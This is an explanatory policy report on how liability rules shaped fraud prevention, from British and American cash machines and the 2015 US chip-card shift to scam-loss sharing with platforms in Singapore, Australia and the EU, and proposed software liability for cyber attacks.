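British banks bought hardware security modules, locked-down computers that hide PINs from a bank's own programmers, while most American banks just encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the modules mainly as evidence to use when disputing customers' claims. American banks had to refund the customer anyway, so a module was worth buying only if it prevented enough fraud to cover its cost. In riskier cities such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks used cameras at the machines to settle disputes.

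### How strong the cash-machine evidence is

Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that American banks spent less on security than European banks, spent it more effectively and "suffered much less fraud". The evidence for this comparison is weaker than its fame suggests.

The claim about spending relies on one type of equipment. Security module salesmen told Anderson that only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought the devices by late 1990. That figure doesn't measure total security budgets, which also include spending on cameras.

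The claim about fraud is weaker still. The 2001 paper gives no loss figures for either country, and the survey it cites was designed to find out how fraud happened. Anderson did the survey for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read victims' statements, which are good sources on how thieves worked but can't show which country had more theft. The banks' error rate was also disputed. A British minister put it at 1 in 1.5 million withdrawals in 1992, the figure rose to 1 in 34,000 during the lawsuit, and Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000.

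The usual explanation for the spending gap also came later. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that the gap still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. British banks didn't have to pay for fraud, so they became careless. This is plausible, but a narrower claim has better support. A bank that can blame its customers for fraud has a reason to buy security that helps it win disputes with them, whether or not that security stops thieves.

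Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* tries to show the same effect with recent American data. It sorts the complaints that the FBI's IC3 received in 2023 by who usually bears the loss. Losses came to $628 million for crimes where banks and other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion for crimes where victims usually do.

Most of that gap could have other causes. An investment scam can take someone's savings, while a thief with a stolen card number usually gets much less. People whose bank has refunded them also have little reason to report the fraud to the FBI. IC3 recorded $174 million of credit card and cheque fraud that year, but the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* puts fraud on larger banks' debit and prepaid cards at $17.63 per $10,000 spent, or roughly $5 billion. Victims underreport scams too, so the true ratio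 is unknown, and Moore's figures can't establish it.

### The chip-card rule of October 2015

The American move to chip cards left much better records. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy practically useless. Britain switched to chip cards between 2002 and 2006. The American government never required chip cards, so card networks such as Visa and Mastercard encouraged the switch by changing who was liable for fraud.

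Before 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud committed with it in a shop. From that date, the shop paid for counterfeit fraud if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. In every other case the bank still paid. A bank could therefore shift some losses to shops by issuing chip cards, and a shop could shift them back by installing a chip terminal.

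Banks and shops both adopted chip technology. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, reports that payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card made up less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015. By 2022, they made up nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, and 60% for prepaid cards.

### What shops lost in the first year

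Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, measured how much the rule cost shops at first, with Markiewicz and Minhas, in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (2018). They compared chargebacks, in which a bank takes the money for a disputed payment back from the shop, in the year from October 2013 and the year from October 2015. Their data came from companies that process card payments for shops, and covered just over 20% of Visa and Mastercard payments made without a PIN in the first year and about 30% in the second.

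The results are in basis points, or hundredths of 1%. A loss of one basis point is $1 lost for every $10,000 spent.

| Type of shop | Fraud loss before the rule | Fraud loss after | Share of in-person spending by chip, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shops | 1.0 | 6.9 | 26% |
| Department and clothing stores | 1.4 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Food stores and pharmacies | 0.5 | 6.7 | 46% |
| Travel companies | 3.3 | 7.3 | 18% |
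| Restaurants | 1.0 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Petrol stations | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1% |

Shops' fraud losses on in-person payments rose more than sixfold. Total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments didn't rise over the same period, so most of the shops' increase was existing fraud that others had previously paid for.

Department stores and food stores had the highest losses on magnetic-stripe payments after the rule, and they had also moved furthest towards chips. That is what one would expect if liability was driving adoption, but it isn't proof, because large chains may also have found it easier to get their terminals working.

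After the rule, shops lost 9.2 basis points to fraud on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Banks pay for most fraud on chip payments, so it hardly appears in shops' losses. When everyone's losses are counted, chip payments were still safer, but by much less. In 2016, credit card fraud was 12.2 basis points on chip payments and 16.0 on stripe payments, and debit card fraud was 2.7 on chip and 5.9 on stripe.

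### Fraud after the switch

To see what happened to fraud itself, Hayashi used the Federal Reserve's surveys of debit card fraud at larger banks, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of debit spending. American debit payments travel over two types of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked customers for a signature. Networks such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse grew out of cash-machine systems and traditionally ask for a PIN. The table combines Hayashi's rates with the update that the Kansas City Fed published in February 2026:

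| In-person debit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Counterfeit fraud on the PIN networks nearly halved by 2021. Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then returned to its starting level, even though chip payments were becoming the norm. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on those networks.

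Australia and France had far less in-person card fraud than the United States. In both countries, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 basis points in 2021. All in-person card fraud came to less than 1 basis point in Australia and slightly more than 1 in France, compared with 3.7 on the American PIN networks and 14.9 on the signature networks.

The foreign figures include credit cards and the American ones don't, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is harder to estimate how much fraud America would have had without chips, because every large network changed its rules at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Counterfeiting might have grown much more if all cards had kept only a stripe.

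### Why chips didn't stop the fraud

A chip shows that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together. American signature networks kept signatures instead, then dropped them in 2018, so a thief could use a stolen chip card without knowing anything about its owner. Some PIN networks now also allow small payments without a PIN.

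This is probably the main reason for the rise in stolen-card fraud, although comparing the two types of network exaggerates how much fraud a PIN prevents. American debit cards must work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and a thief who doesn't know the PIN can often make a signature payment instead. Some of the fraud missing from the PIN networks has therefore moved to the signature networks.

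Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals fit hidden readers, called skimmers, to cash machines, shop terminals and petrol pumps to copy the stripe. They make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe and accept the payment.

Hayashi thinks skimming may partly explain the rise in counterfeit fraud after 2017. But fallback payments probably weren't the whole problem, because banks generally pay for counterfeit fraud on those payments, and in 2021 shops bore 7.9 basis points of in-person fraud on the signature networks while banks bore only 4.3. Much of the fraud was probably still happening in the shrinking number of places that couldn't read chips at all.

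Petrol stations were among the last of these places, because the networks exempted them from the rule until October 2020. In the first year after other shops became liable, only 1% of in-person spending at petrol stations was by chip. Their fraud losses quadrupled, although their own liability had not changed. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were exploiting the stripe while they still could.

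Some small shops bought chip terminals and still had to pay for counterfeit fraud, because a terminal couldn't process chip payments until it was certified. The queue for certification was long, and large retailers may have had priority. Visa responded in 2016 by no longer charging shops for counterfeit payments under $25 and by limiting how many payments on one account a bank could charge back. The delays help explain the high losses of the first year, but not the fraud of 2021.

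### Whether the fraud moved online

When a chip makes it harder to use a counterfeit card in a shop, a criminal can type the stolen number into a website instead. Hayashi (2025) notes in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration* that many countries saw a sharp rise in online and telephone card fraud immediately after they adopted chips.

In America, the rise in online fraud did not speed up after the rule, at least for debit cards. On the signature networks, the online fraud rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points in the two years before the rule and by less than 2 points in the two years after it. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less need to move online, because they could still use magnetic stripes and stolen cards in shops, and that American companies had already adopted tools against online fraud, since online shopping was much bigger in 2015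 than when other countries switched to chip cards.

The evidence for credit cards suggests the opposite. Online credit card fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points between 2015 and 2016, according to Federal Reserve estimates cited by Hayashi and colleagues. The Federal Reserve says that chip cards pushed fraud from shops to remote payments. Some displacement therefore seems likely, but nobody has measured how much.

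Total online fraud is a poor guide to whether criminals changed their methods, because people now buy much more online. Online debit spending on the signature networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. If fraud had stayed at 15 basis points of that spending, losses would still have risen from $540 million to $2.7 billion. By 2023, remote payments accounted for 54% of debit fraud losses at the larger banks.

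For years, Australia and France had higher rates of online card fraud than America. Australia's rate stayed above 20 basis points until 2019 and France's until 2020. Both fell as companies checked customers' identities more strictly, replaced card numbers with substitute codes and monitored payments in real time. By 2023, the rate was 19.2 basis points in Australia and 10.3 in the European Economic Area, both below the American debit rates.

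3D Secure is an identity check that asks an online customer for something extra, such as a one-time password or a fingerprint. American shops generally pay for online fraud, but if they use 3D Secure, the bank bears the loss instead. The chip rule gave shops much the same incentive, yet few American shops have adopted 3D Secure compared with those in Australia, Britain and the European Union. One likely reason is that an extra step can drive away honest customers, whereas a working chip terminal loses a shop few sales.

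### Paying for a terminal or paying for fraud

The chip rule gave shops a strong reason to install a terminal and little reason to do anything more. Once a shop could read chips, the bank generally paid for counterfeit fraud there, so the shop gained nothing by turning away a card with a damaged chip. Under the British refund rule, by contrast, a bank that buys better software still has to pay for the scams that get through.

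Shops couldn't have fixed the largest weakness anyway. A shop may be able to prevent fraud most cheaply when the problem is an old terminal, but the card networks and banks decide whether a card needs a PIN. On the signature networks, banks lost less to in-person fraud in 2021 than in 2015, although stolen-card fraud had nearly tripled. The rule had reduced what fraud cost the banks, which weakened their reason to require PINs.

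Customers' share of debit fraud losses at the larger banks also rose, from less than 2% in 2011 to almost 22% in 2023, although the rule was never meant to affect them. The law that protects them didn't change between 2011 and 2021. It generally limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report a missing card within two business days of noticing, and to $500 if they take longer, but the loss can be unlimited if they don't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of the statement. Hayashi suggests that customers may have become slower to report fraud or banks stricter about refunds, but the data can't show which.

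The liability rule got American shops to buy the technology the card networks had specified. But cutting fraud to Australian or French levels would also have required PINs and an end to the magnetic stripe, and the rule didn't make anyone pay for omitting PINs or keeping the stripe.

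## Sharing scam losses with online platforms and phone companies

A British bank that refunds a scam victim usually sees only the final payment, and it cannot remove the advertisement or block the phone call that started the scam. Before the payment, the criminal may have advertised on a social network, chatted with the victim for weeks on a messaging app, or called from a spoofed number. The companies that carried these ads, messages and calls had earlier chances to stop the scam, but they generally lose nothing when it succeeds.

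Online platforms and phone companies should arguably share scam losses because they may be able to prevent them most cheaply. Removing one fake advertisement, for example, could cost less than questioning every customer who responds to it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) complains that banks are "the only sector required to reimburse customers" while other companies profit from fraud on their services. UK Finance represents the banks, so it has an interest in making other companies share the cost.

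### Where scams begin

UK Finance also publishes data on where British APP scams started, based on what victims told their banks:

| Where the scam began | Share of cases, 2022 | Share of cases, 2025 | Share of losses, 2022 | Share of losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Phone networks | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
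| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

Most scams begin online, but many involve fake sellers who take small sums. A scam that begins on a phone network costs more than three times as much on average, so phone networks account for almost as much of the losses as all online services combined.

The trend is less certain, because by 2025 the banks couldn't tell where a quarter of the losses had begun. Excluding those losses, the phone networks' share fell from 47% to 37% and the online share rose from 38% to 42%. UK Finance can't check individual cases, and victims don't always know how a criminal found them.

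Cavaglieri's *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms* describes a survey of 1,501 British fraud victims by the consumer organisation Which?. Among people who had authorised the payment themselves, 28% mentioned Facebook, 17% WhatsApp and 10% Instagram. Meta owns all three, but they have a great many users, so the survey doesn't show that they are riskier per user than smaller services. When criminals made contact by message, call or text, 61% of them spoofed a number.

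The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to publish better data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, but it had apparently not done so by early December.

Some evidence suggests that platforms could catch more scams. UK Finance says that when it shared intelligence with a major platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the platform might have gone from catching 10% of them to 13%, or from 60% to 78%.

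Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, makes large platforms responsible for stopping scams on their services. But Ramsey writes in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that enforcement of the rules on fraudulent advertising won't start until at least 2027.

### Three ways to share the loss

Singapore, Australia and the European Union have chosen different ways to involve companies other than banks:

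| | Singapore | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may have to pay** | Banks and payment firms, then mobile operators | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | Banks, which can sometimes recover the money from platforms |
| **What triggers payment** | Breaking a listed duty | Breaking a duty; the government has also proposed automatic refunds for small losses | For banks, a scammer posing as the victim's own bank; for platforms, leaving up content they knew was illegal |
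| **Scams covered** | Phishing that leads to unauthorised payments | Scams in general | Bank impersonation and unauthorised payments |
| **Start** | 16 December 2024 | Most duties on 31 March 2027 | Probably late 2028 |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework sets the order in which parties must cover scam losses, which Fintech News Singapore calls a "waterfall". A bank that failed in its duties pays first. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator didn't, the operator pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The duties include fraud monitoring, real-time alerts and scam filtering, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework*.

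The framework applies when, for example, a text message sends a customer to a copy of the bank's website and a thief uses the password typed there to take money. It doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves. Goh and Tok, two lawyers in Singapore, note that after a public consultation the regulators added a duty for banks to monitor for fraud. This inconveniences honest customers, and DBS's *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* warns that the bank may delay some transactions by up to 24 hours.

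The framework's effect on losses is unclear. The law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024) notes that separate guidelines protecting users of electronic payments were due to take effect at the same time. Comparing losses before and after that date therefore couldn't separate the effects of the two.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also covers platforms. The government chose in May 2026 which banks, phone companies and platforms to regulate first, and has published draft codes for them. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists duties to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A company that breaches these duties could face a penalty of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims could sue it for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). Victims will also be able to complain about all three kinds of company to one free service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, according to ASIC's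 *Scams Prevention Framework*.

The penalties give companies a reason to take care even if few victims make claims. But penalties don't compensate victims, who still depend on damages, complaints and refunds. The government has proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. That would spare victims a long dispute over which company was at fault for a small loss, although companies that had met their duties might have to contribute. Most of the duties haven't taken effect, so there are no results yet.

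The EU's Payment Services Regulation isn't law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

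Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) produced in April, a consumer's bank must refund them in full if a scammer posed as the bank and used a channel that seemed to belong to it, such as its phone number. The consumer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse if it proves that the consumer was dishonest or grossly negligent.

A platform must repay the bank if illegal content on its service led to the payment and the platform knew about the content but failed to remove it quickly. This covers only refunds for bank impersonation and unauthorised payments. If someone sends money to a fake investment fund advertised on the platform, the bank normally owes no refund, so the platform has nothing to repay. This is a large gap, since investment scams made up 38% of British APP losses in 2025. Phone companies must take measures against spoofing,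 but national law determines whether a bank can recover money from them.

The regulation would also slow some refunds. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes a Polish woman who lost about €700 after entering her bank login on a fake website. The court ruled in October that under current law, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, and can try to recover the money afterwards. The April text would let the bank investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding if it had good reason to suspect gross negligence.

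### Who would pay for the cloned voice

The father who sent $5,000 to a scammer imitating his daughter would fare very differently under the four rules. The table compares his case with an investment scam that begins with an advertisement on a social network:

| Rule | Cloned voice of a relative | Fake investment advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | His bank and the mule account's bank, half each, apart from up to £100 | The same two kinds of bank, up to £85,000 |
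| Singapore | The father | The victim |
| Australia | Any bank or phone company that broke a duty; otherwise the father | Any bank or platform that broke a duty; otherwise the victim |
| European Union | Usually the father | Usually the victim |

In Singapore, the father would get nothing under the framework because he made the payment himself. The spoofed number wouldn't change that.

In Australia, his loss would be too large for the proposed automatic refund, so he would need to show that a company had failed in its duties. The obvious candidates would be the phone company that let the false number through and, if it had ignored signs of fraud, the bank that held the mule account. The platform where the scammer found the daughter's video would probably owe nothing, because the video was genuine.

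In the EU, the father would get a full refund if the cloned voice had claimed to be calling from his bank. Because it claimed to be his daughter, he would have to rely on his bank's general duties. The bank must monitor payments and suspend any that it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect of fraud. If it can't prove that it did so, it bears the loss. But under the April text, an unusual payment alone doesn't justify suspicion, and this scam may look to the bank like only an unusual payment.

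The EU rule's exception for family impersonation is a large one. The Portugal Brief reports a police warning that WhatsApp account takeovers had nearly tripled in Portugal since September. Criminals use the accounts to ask the owner's relatives for money.

The father does best under the British rule, although the phone company still pays nothing. The other designs involve more companies but give the victim of this scam less certainty of a refund. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Britain was the only country that required refunds for APP scams.

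### The case against charging platforms

Meta told Which? that scammers use "increasingly sophisticated tactics" to avoid detection and that it fights them because scams are bad for its business. If so, it already has some reason to act, but the loss of trust is spread over many users and years, while a refund is an immediate cost. British banks responded much more to refunds than to published rankings of their performance.

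A platform can also object that it doesn't see the payment. An ad for a used car looks the same whether the seller delivers the car or disappears with the deposit. Banks can supply some of this information, as they did in the UK Finance trial. The EU text requires them to tell platforms about fraudulent content that led to payment fraud. The platform then has to pay only if it does nothing about content it knows is illegal.

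That answers the objection but weakens the incentive. The platform owes nothing for losses that occur before it learns of an advertisement, and the scammer can post a new one after the platform removes the first. Under the EU text, platforms also have no general duty to search for illegal activity. A platform that searches anyway may have to pay for losses from scams that it finds but is slow to remove.

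Stricter liability could make platforms remove too much. Suppose, hypothetically, that an advertisement earns a platform €50 and has a 1% chance of being a scam that costs users €10,000. A platform liable for those losses would expect to pay €100, so it would refuse the advertisement. Refusing 100 such advertisements would, on average, prevent €10,000 of losses but turn away 99 honest advertisers. If each of them would have made €200 from the advertisement, they would lose €19,800 in total. AI providers face the same misuse-use tradeoff with their filters.

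The best reply is to check things that honest advertisers can easily prove. The EU text requires very large platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for an authorisation or registration number, or similar proof, and to refuse those who don't provide it. This does little harm to genuine investment firms. A scammer could copy a real firm's number, so the platform also needs to check that the advertiser is that firm, but the text requires only "best efforts" at this check, and only where automated tools can do it proportionately.

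This reply doesn't work for every scam. Someone selling a used phone has no financial licence, and a romance scammer's messages can look like anyone else's. UK Finance wants the government to make marketplaces verify sellers and protect payments, which would help people buying phones but not victims of romance scams. Blocking spoofed calls is easier to justify, because few honest callers need to display a number they have no right to use. Charging phone companies for spoofed calls is therefore more reasonable than charging a messaging service for every conversation that turns out to be a scam.

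Sharing the loss could also make banks less careful. In the earlier example, splitting losses three ways left the bank with too small a share to justify its own measure. Singapore's waterfall avoids this by making the bank pay first, so a bank can't reduce its bill by blaming the phone company. But a phone company pays nothing if the bank also failed. If banks had broken a duty in 30% of the cases that a phone company mishandled, the phone company would pay nothing in those cases and have less reason to improve.

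Another weakness of lists of duties is that a company that has met them all gains nothing by stopping more scams, much like an American shop that had installed a chip terminal. Strict liability avoids this problem, but it would make platforms pay for scams they had no realistic chance of noticing. Nobody knows yet how much platforms would improve under either approach, because Singapore's framework doesn't make them pay for losses and the Australian and EU rules haven't started.

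### How cheaper deception changes the division

AI increases the number of scams that criminals can attempt. Ruth Ray of UK Finance says in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* that AI makes criminals' messages more sophisticated and lets them quickly build websites that make a business look legitimate. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, found 62% more scam attempts in 2025 across more than 100 million accounts at nine British financial institutions. UK Finance counted only 7% more confirmed APP cases.

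The two figures come from different data, and BioCatch may have become better at noticing attempts. Neither measures how much of the increase was due to AI. But they are consistent with most of the additional attempts failing. Losses to scammers posing as the police or a bank fell by 18% in 2025, to the lowest level UK Finance has recorded, although voice cloning was already cheap. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings during payments, but it hasn't separated their effect from that of banks' other controls.

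A scam has to reach a victim and move money, however little it costs to produce. Suppose criminals make a million attempts, platforms and phone companies block half of them, 1% of the people reached try to pay, and banks stop 40% of those payments. That leaves 3,000 successful scams. If AI doubles the attempts and nothing else changes, 6,000 succeed. Banks acting alone would have to stop 70% of the payments to get back to 3,000. If platforms and phone companies blocked 65% of the attempts, banks would need to stop only about 57%.

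The additional attempts are also harder for banks to handle than for platforms and phone companies. Software can block spoofed calls and fake advertisements in bulk, but persuading a frightened customer not to pay can take hours of bank staff's time. The case for stopping scams before they reach anyone therefore gets stronger as AI lets criminals attempt more of them.

Whether companies must pay for losses or only for breaking duties also matters more because of AI. If the number of successful scams doubles, a company that refunds every victim must pay twice as much, which gives it more reason to improve its controls. A company that owes money only for breaking a duty could meet the same duties as before and pay nothing extra, while its customers bear the additional losses. Countries that rely on duties would have to keep tightening them as scams become cheaper to run.

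## Applying the fraud evidence to cyber attacks

The British refund rule and the American chip-card rule both got companies to spend money on prevention by making them pay for losses. Governments could try the same with cyber attacks, for example by making the company that shipped a flawed program, or the hospital that never installed the patch, pay for the damage. How well that would work depends on how similar cyber attacks are to payment fraud.

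### What made payments suitable

A fraudulent payment has an exact value, and it has to leave one account and arrive in another. The banks at both ends can nearly always afford a refund, and they can buy controls such as payment delays and name checks. Most cyber attacks lack several of these features. The table covers ransomware (malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays), data theft, and attacks on infrastructure such as power grids:

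| What helped with payment fraud | Ransomware | Data theft | Attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss has a clear amount | The ransom does, but the lost work doesn't | Rarely | Rarely, because the harm spreads to everyone who uses the service |
| Losses are frequent and mostly small | Rare for any one organisation, and often large | Rare for any one organisation | Very rare, and possibly enormous |
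| The payer is known and solvent | Sometimes | Sometimes | Known, but the harm may exceed its assets |
| The payer controls a point every attack must pass | No | No | Partly, if it can disconnect the equipment |
| Good controls are on sale | Yes, such as backups | Partly | Partly, because some equipment can't be patched |

The British government estimates scam losses from individual payments, but nobody can add up the losses from a large break-in that way. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. That is about six times what British payment firms refunded to scam victims in the rule's first 18 months. Stolen data is even harder to value. A criminal might use a stolen address in a scam two years later, and if several companies have lost that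 address, the victim can't tell which one to blame.

Frequent losses also help companies learn which controls work. British customers make hundreds of thousands of scam claims a year, so a large bank can change a warning and soon see whether losses fall. But suppose a hospital has a 2% chance of a ransomware attack each year and buys controls that halve that risk. Its chance of getting through ten years without an attack rises from 82% to 90%. It will probably see no attack either way, so it can't tell from its own losses whether the controls worked.

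The biggest difference from fraud is that cyber attackers have many ways in. The Binance thieves used a fake job interview, so making Binance's software suppliers pay for the theft would have given nobody a reason to stop them. A company can patch every flaw in its software and still lose its data to someone with a stolen password. So whoever has to pay for break-ins will control only some of the ways in.

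Cyber security most closely resembles fraud prevention in having good controls. Backups, automatic updates and two-factor authentication all work, and organisations can buy them now. But no software on sale is certain to have no flaws, and Rescorla treats essentially all current software as potentially vulnerable. He thinks AI tools may eventually find and remove all the flaws, but not soon.

The fraud evidence is a reasonable guide to how companies react to costs they can reduce, but a poor guide to how much losses would fall. The drop of a fifth in scam losses is therefore no reason to expect the same drop in ransomware losses. Displacement may be worse than in fraud, since an intruder has more alternatives than a scammer who needs a bank account.

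### Who could pay

The software maker knows the code better than its customers do and can protect all of them with one repair. The operator running the software can't repair the code, but it decides when to install the patch, who gets access and whether to keep backups. It also knows what an attack would put at risk. A school might use a program for its newsletter while a hospital uses the same program for patient records. If the maker had to cover both customers' losses, it would probably raise the price for both.

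Volunteers who maintain free code can't afford to compensate anyone. The companies that earn money from products containing the code are more realistic payers.

Software makers have mostly avoided liability for several reasons. Their licences usually disclaim it. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. Lawyers have also disputed whether software is a product, which matters because strict liability for defects traditionally covers products. And a maker can argue that the hacker, or an operator who didn't install the patch, caused the harm.

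### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes several of these defences for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. The preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, extends this to software that customers use online.

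A maker can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a hacker or other third party contributed to the damage. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was also at fault. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update even if the product was safe when sold.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. If a software defect let the attacker in, these would be the likely results:

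| What happens | Who could claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Ransomware delays an operation and a patient suffers an injury | The patient, but not the hospital |
| Malware wipes the family photos on a home computer | The owner of the photos |
| Thieves copy a shop's customer database | Usually nobody, unless a customer suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A hack stops a car factory for a month | Nobody, if the only harm is lost production |

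Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, may still give these victims a claim. But the directive excludes most of businesses' ransomware losses and most data theft.

Makers also don't have to pay if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. AI should weaken this defence, because it will be hard to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a commercial model can find it in an afternoon.

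The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still liable if the component makes the product defective. This gives the company a reason to pay for repairs, but its competitors benefit from the same repairs, so each may wait for another to pay.

The directive also depends on national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills, and Faegre Drinker (2026) found that many were making no progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't use the directive to sue a private company until the national law passes.

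### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure and repair new flaws without delay. They must normally support a product with free security updates for at least five years. Where applicable, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out.

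Because the rule covers only known flaws, a manufacturer could benefit from not looking for them. The Act counters this by requiring manufacturers to test security regularly and give outsiders a way to report flaws. They must also list at least the main components in their software, which makes it easier to tell which products a flaw in a shared component affects.

One part of the Act, the reporting duty, has been in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty continues after support for a product ends, although manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws.

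ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software used in commercial products, must also report if they are involved in developing it. The Act exempts stewards from fines, and it exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The Act makes manufacturers pay for prevention, but the fines for breaking it don't go to victims. The Act can still help a victim sue, because of a rule in the Product Liability Directive. If a product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

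### Britain and the United States

British rules focus on operators and already cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill would add duties for data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026).

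The government has since widened the bill. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. An amendment from 19 October would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

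The bill was still in Parliament in late November, when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). ComplianceHub's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* forecasts that the bill's main effects won't come until around 2028.

Britain has relied on voluntary codes for software makers, but that may change. In its October budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin notes that the promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document and doesn't specify whether ministers want to let victims sue, impose duties on software makers, or both.

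The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law to hold software makers liable and stop them from disclaiming liability by contract. Congress didn't pass one before that administration ended. American rules have relied more on disclosure. In 2023, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. Disclosure can hurt a company's reputation, but it doesn't make the company cover victims' losses.

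### Whether pressure on companies has worked

The best evidence on disclosure comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. States adopted these laws at different times, which gave researchers the comparison group that the British refund rule lacked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

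The effect is modest, and it may not have come from better security, because people who receive a warning can also protect themselves by watching their accounts. But a company with customers in many states may have improved its security everywhere after the first few laws, in which case comparing states would understate the effect.

Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to buy encryption. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used it. Losses from insider fraud and missing computers rose. Hospitals that expected trouble may have been more likely to buy encryption, so the study doesn't show that encryption caused the rise. But it does suggest that the exemption has the same problem as the chip-card rule, which got shops to install a technology without making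 them deal with the fraud it couldn't stop.

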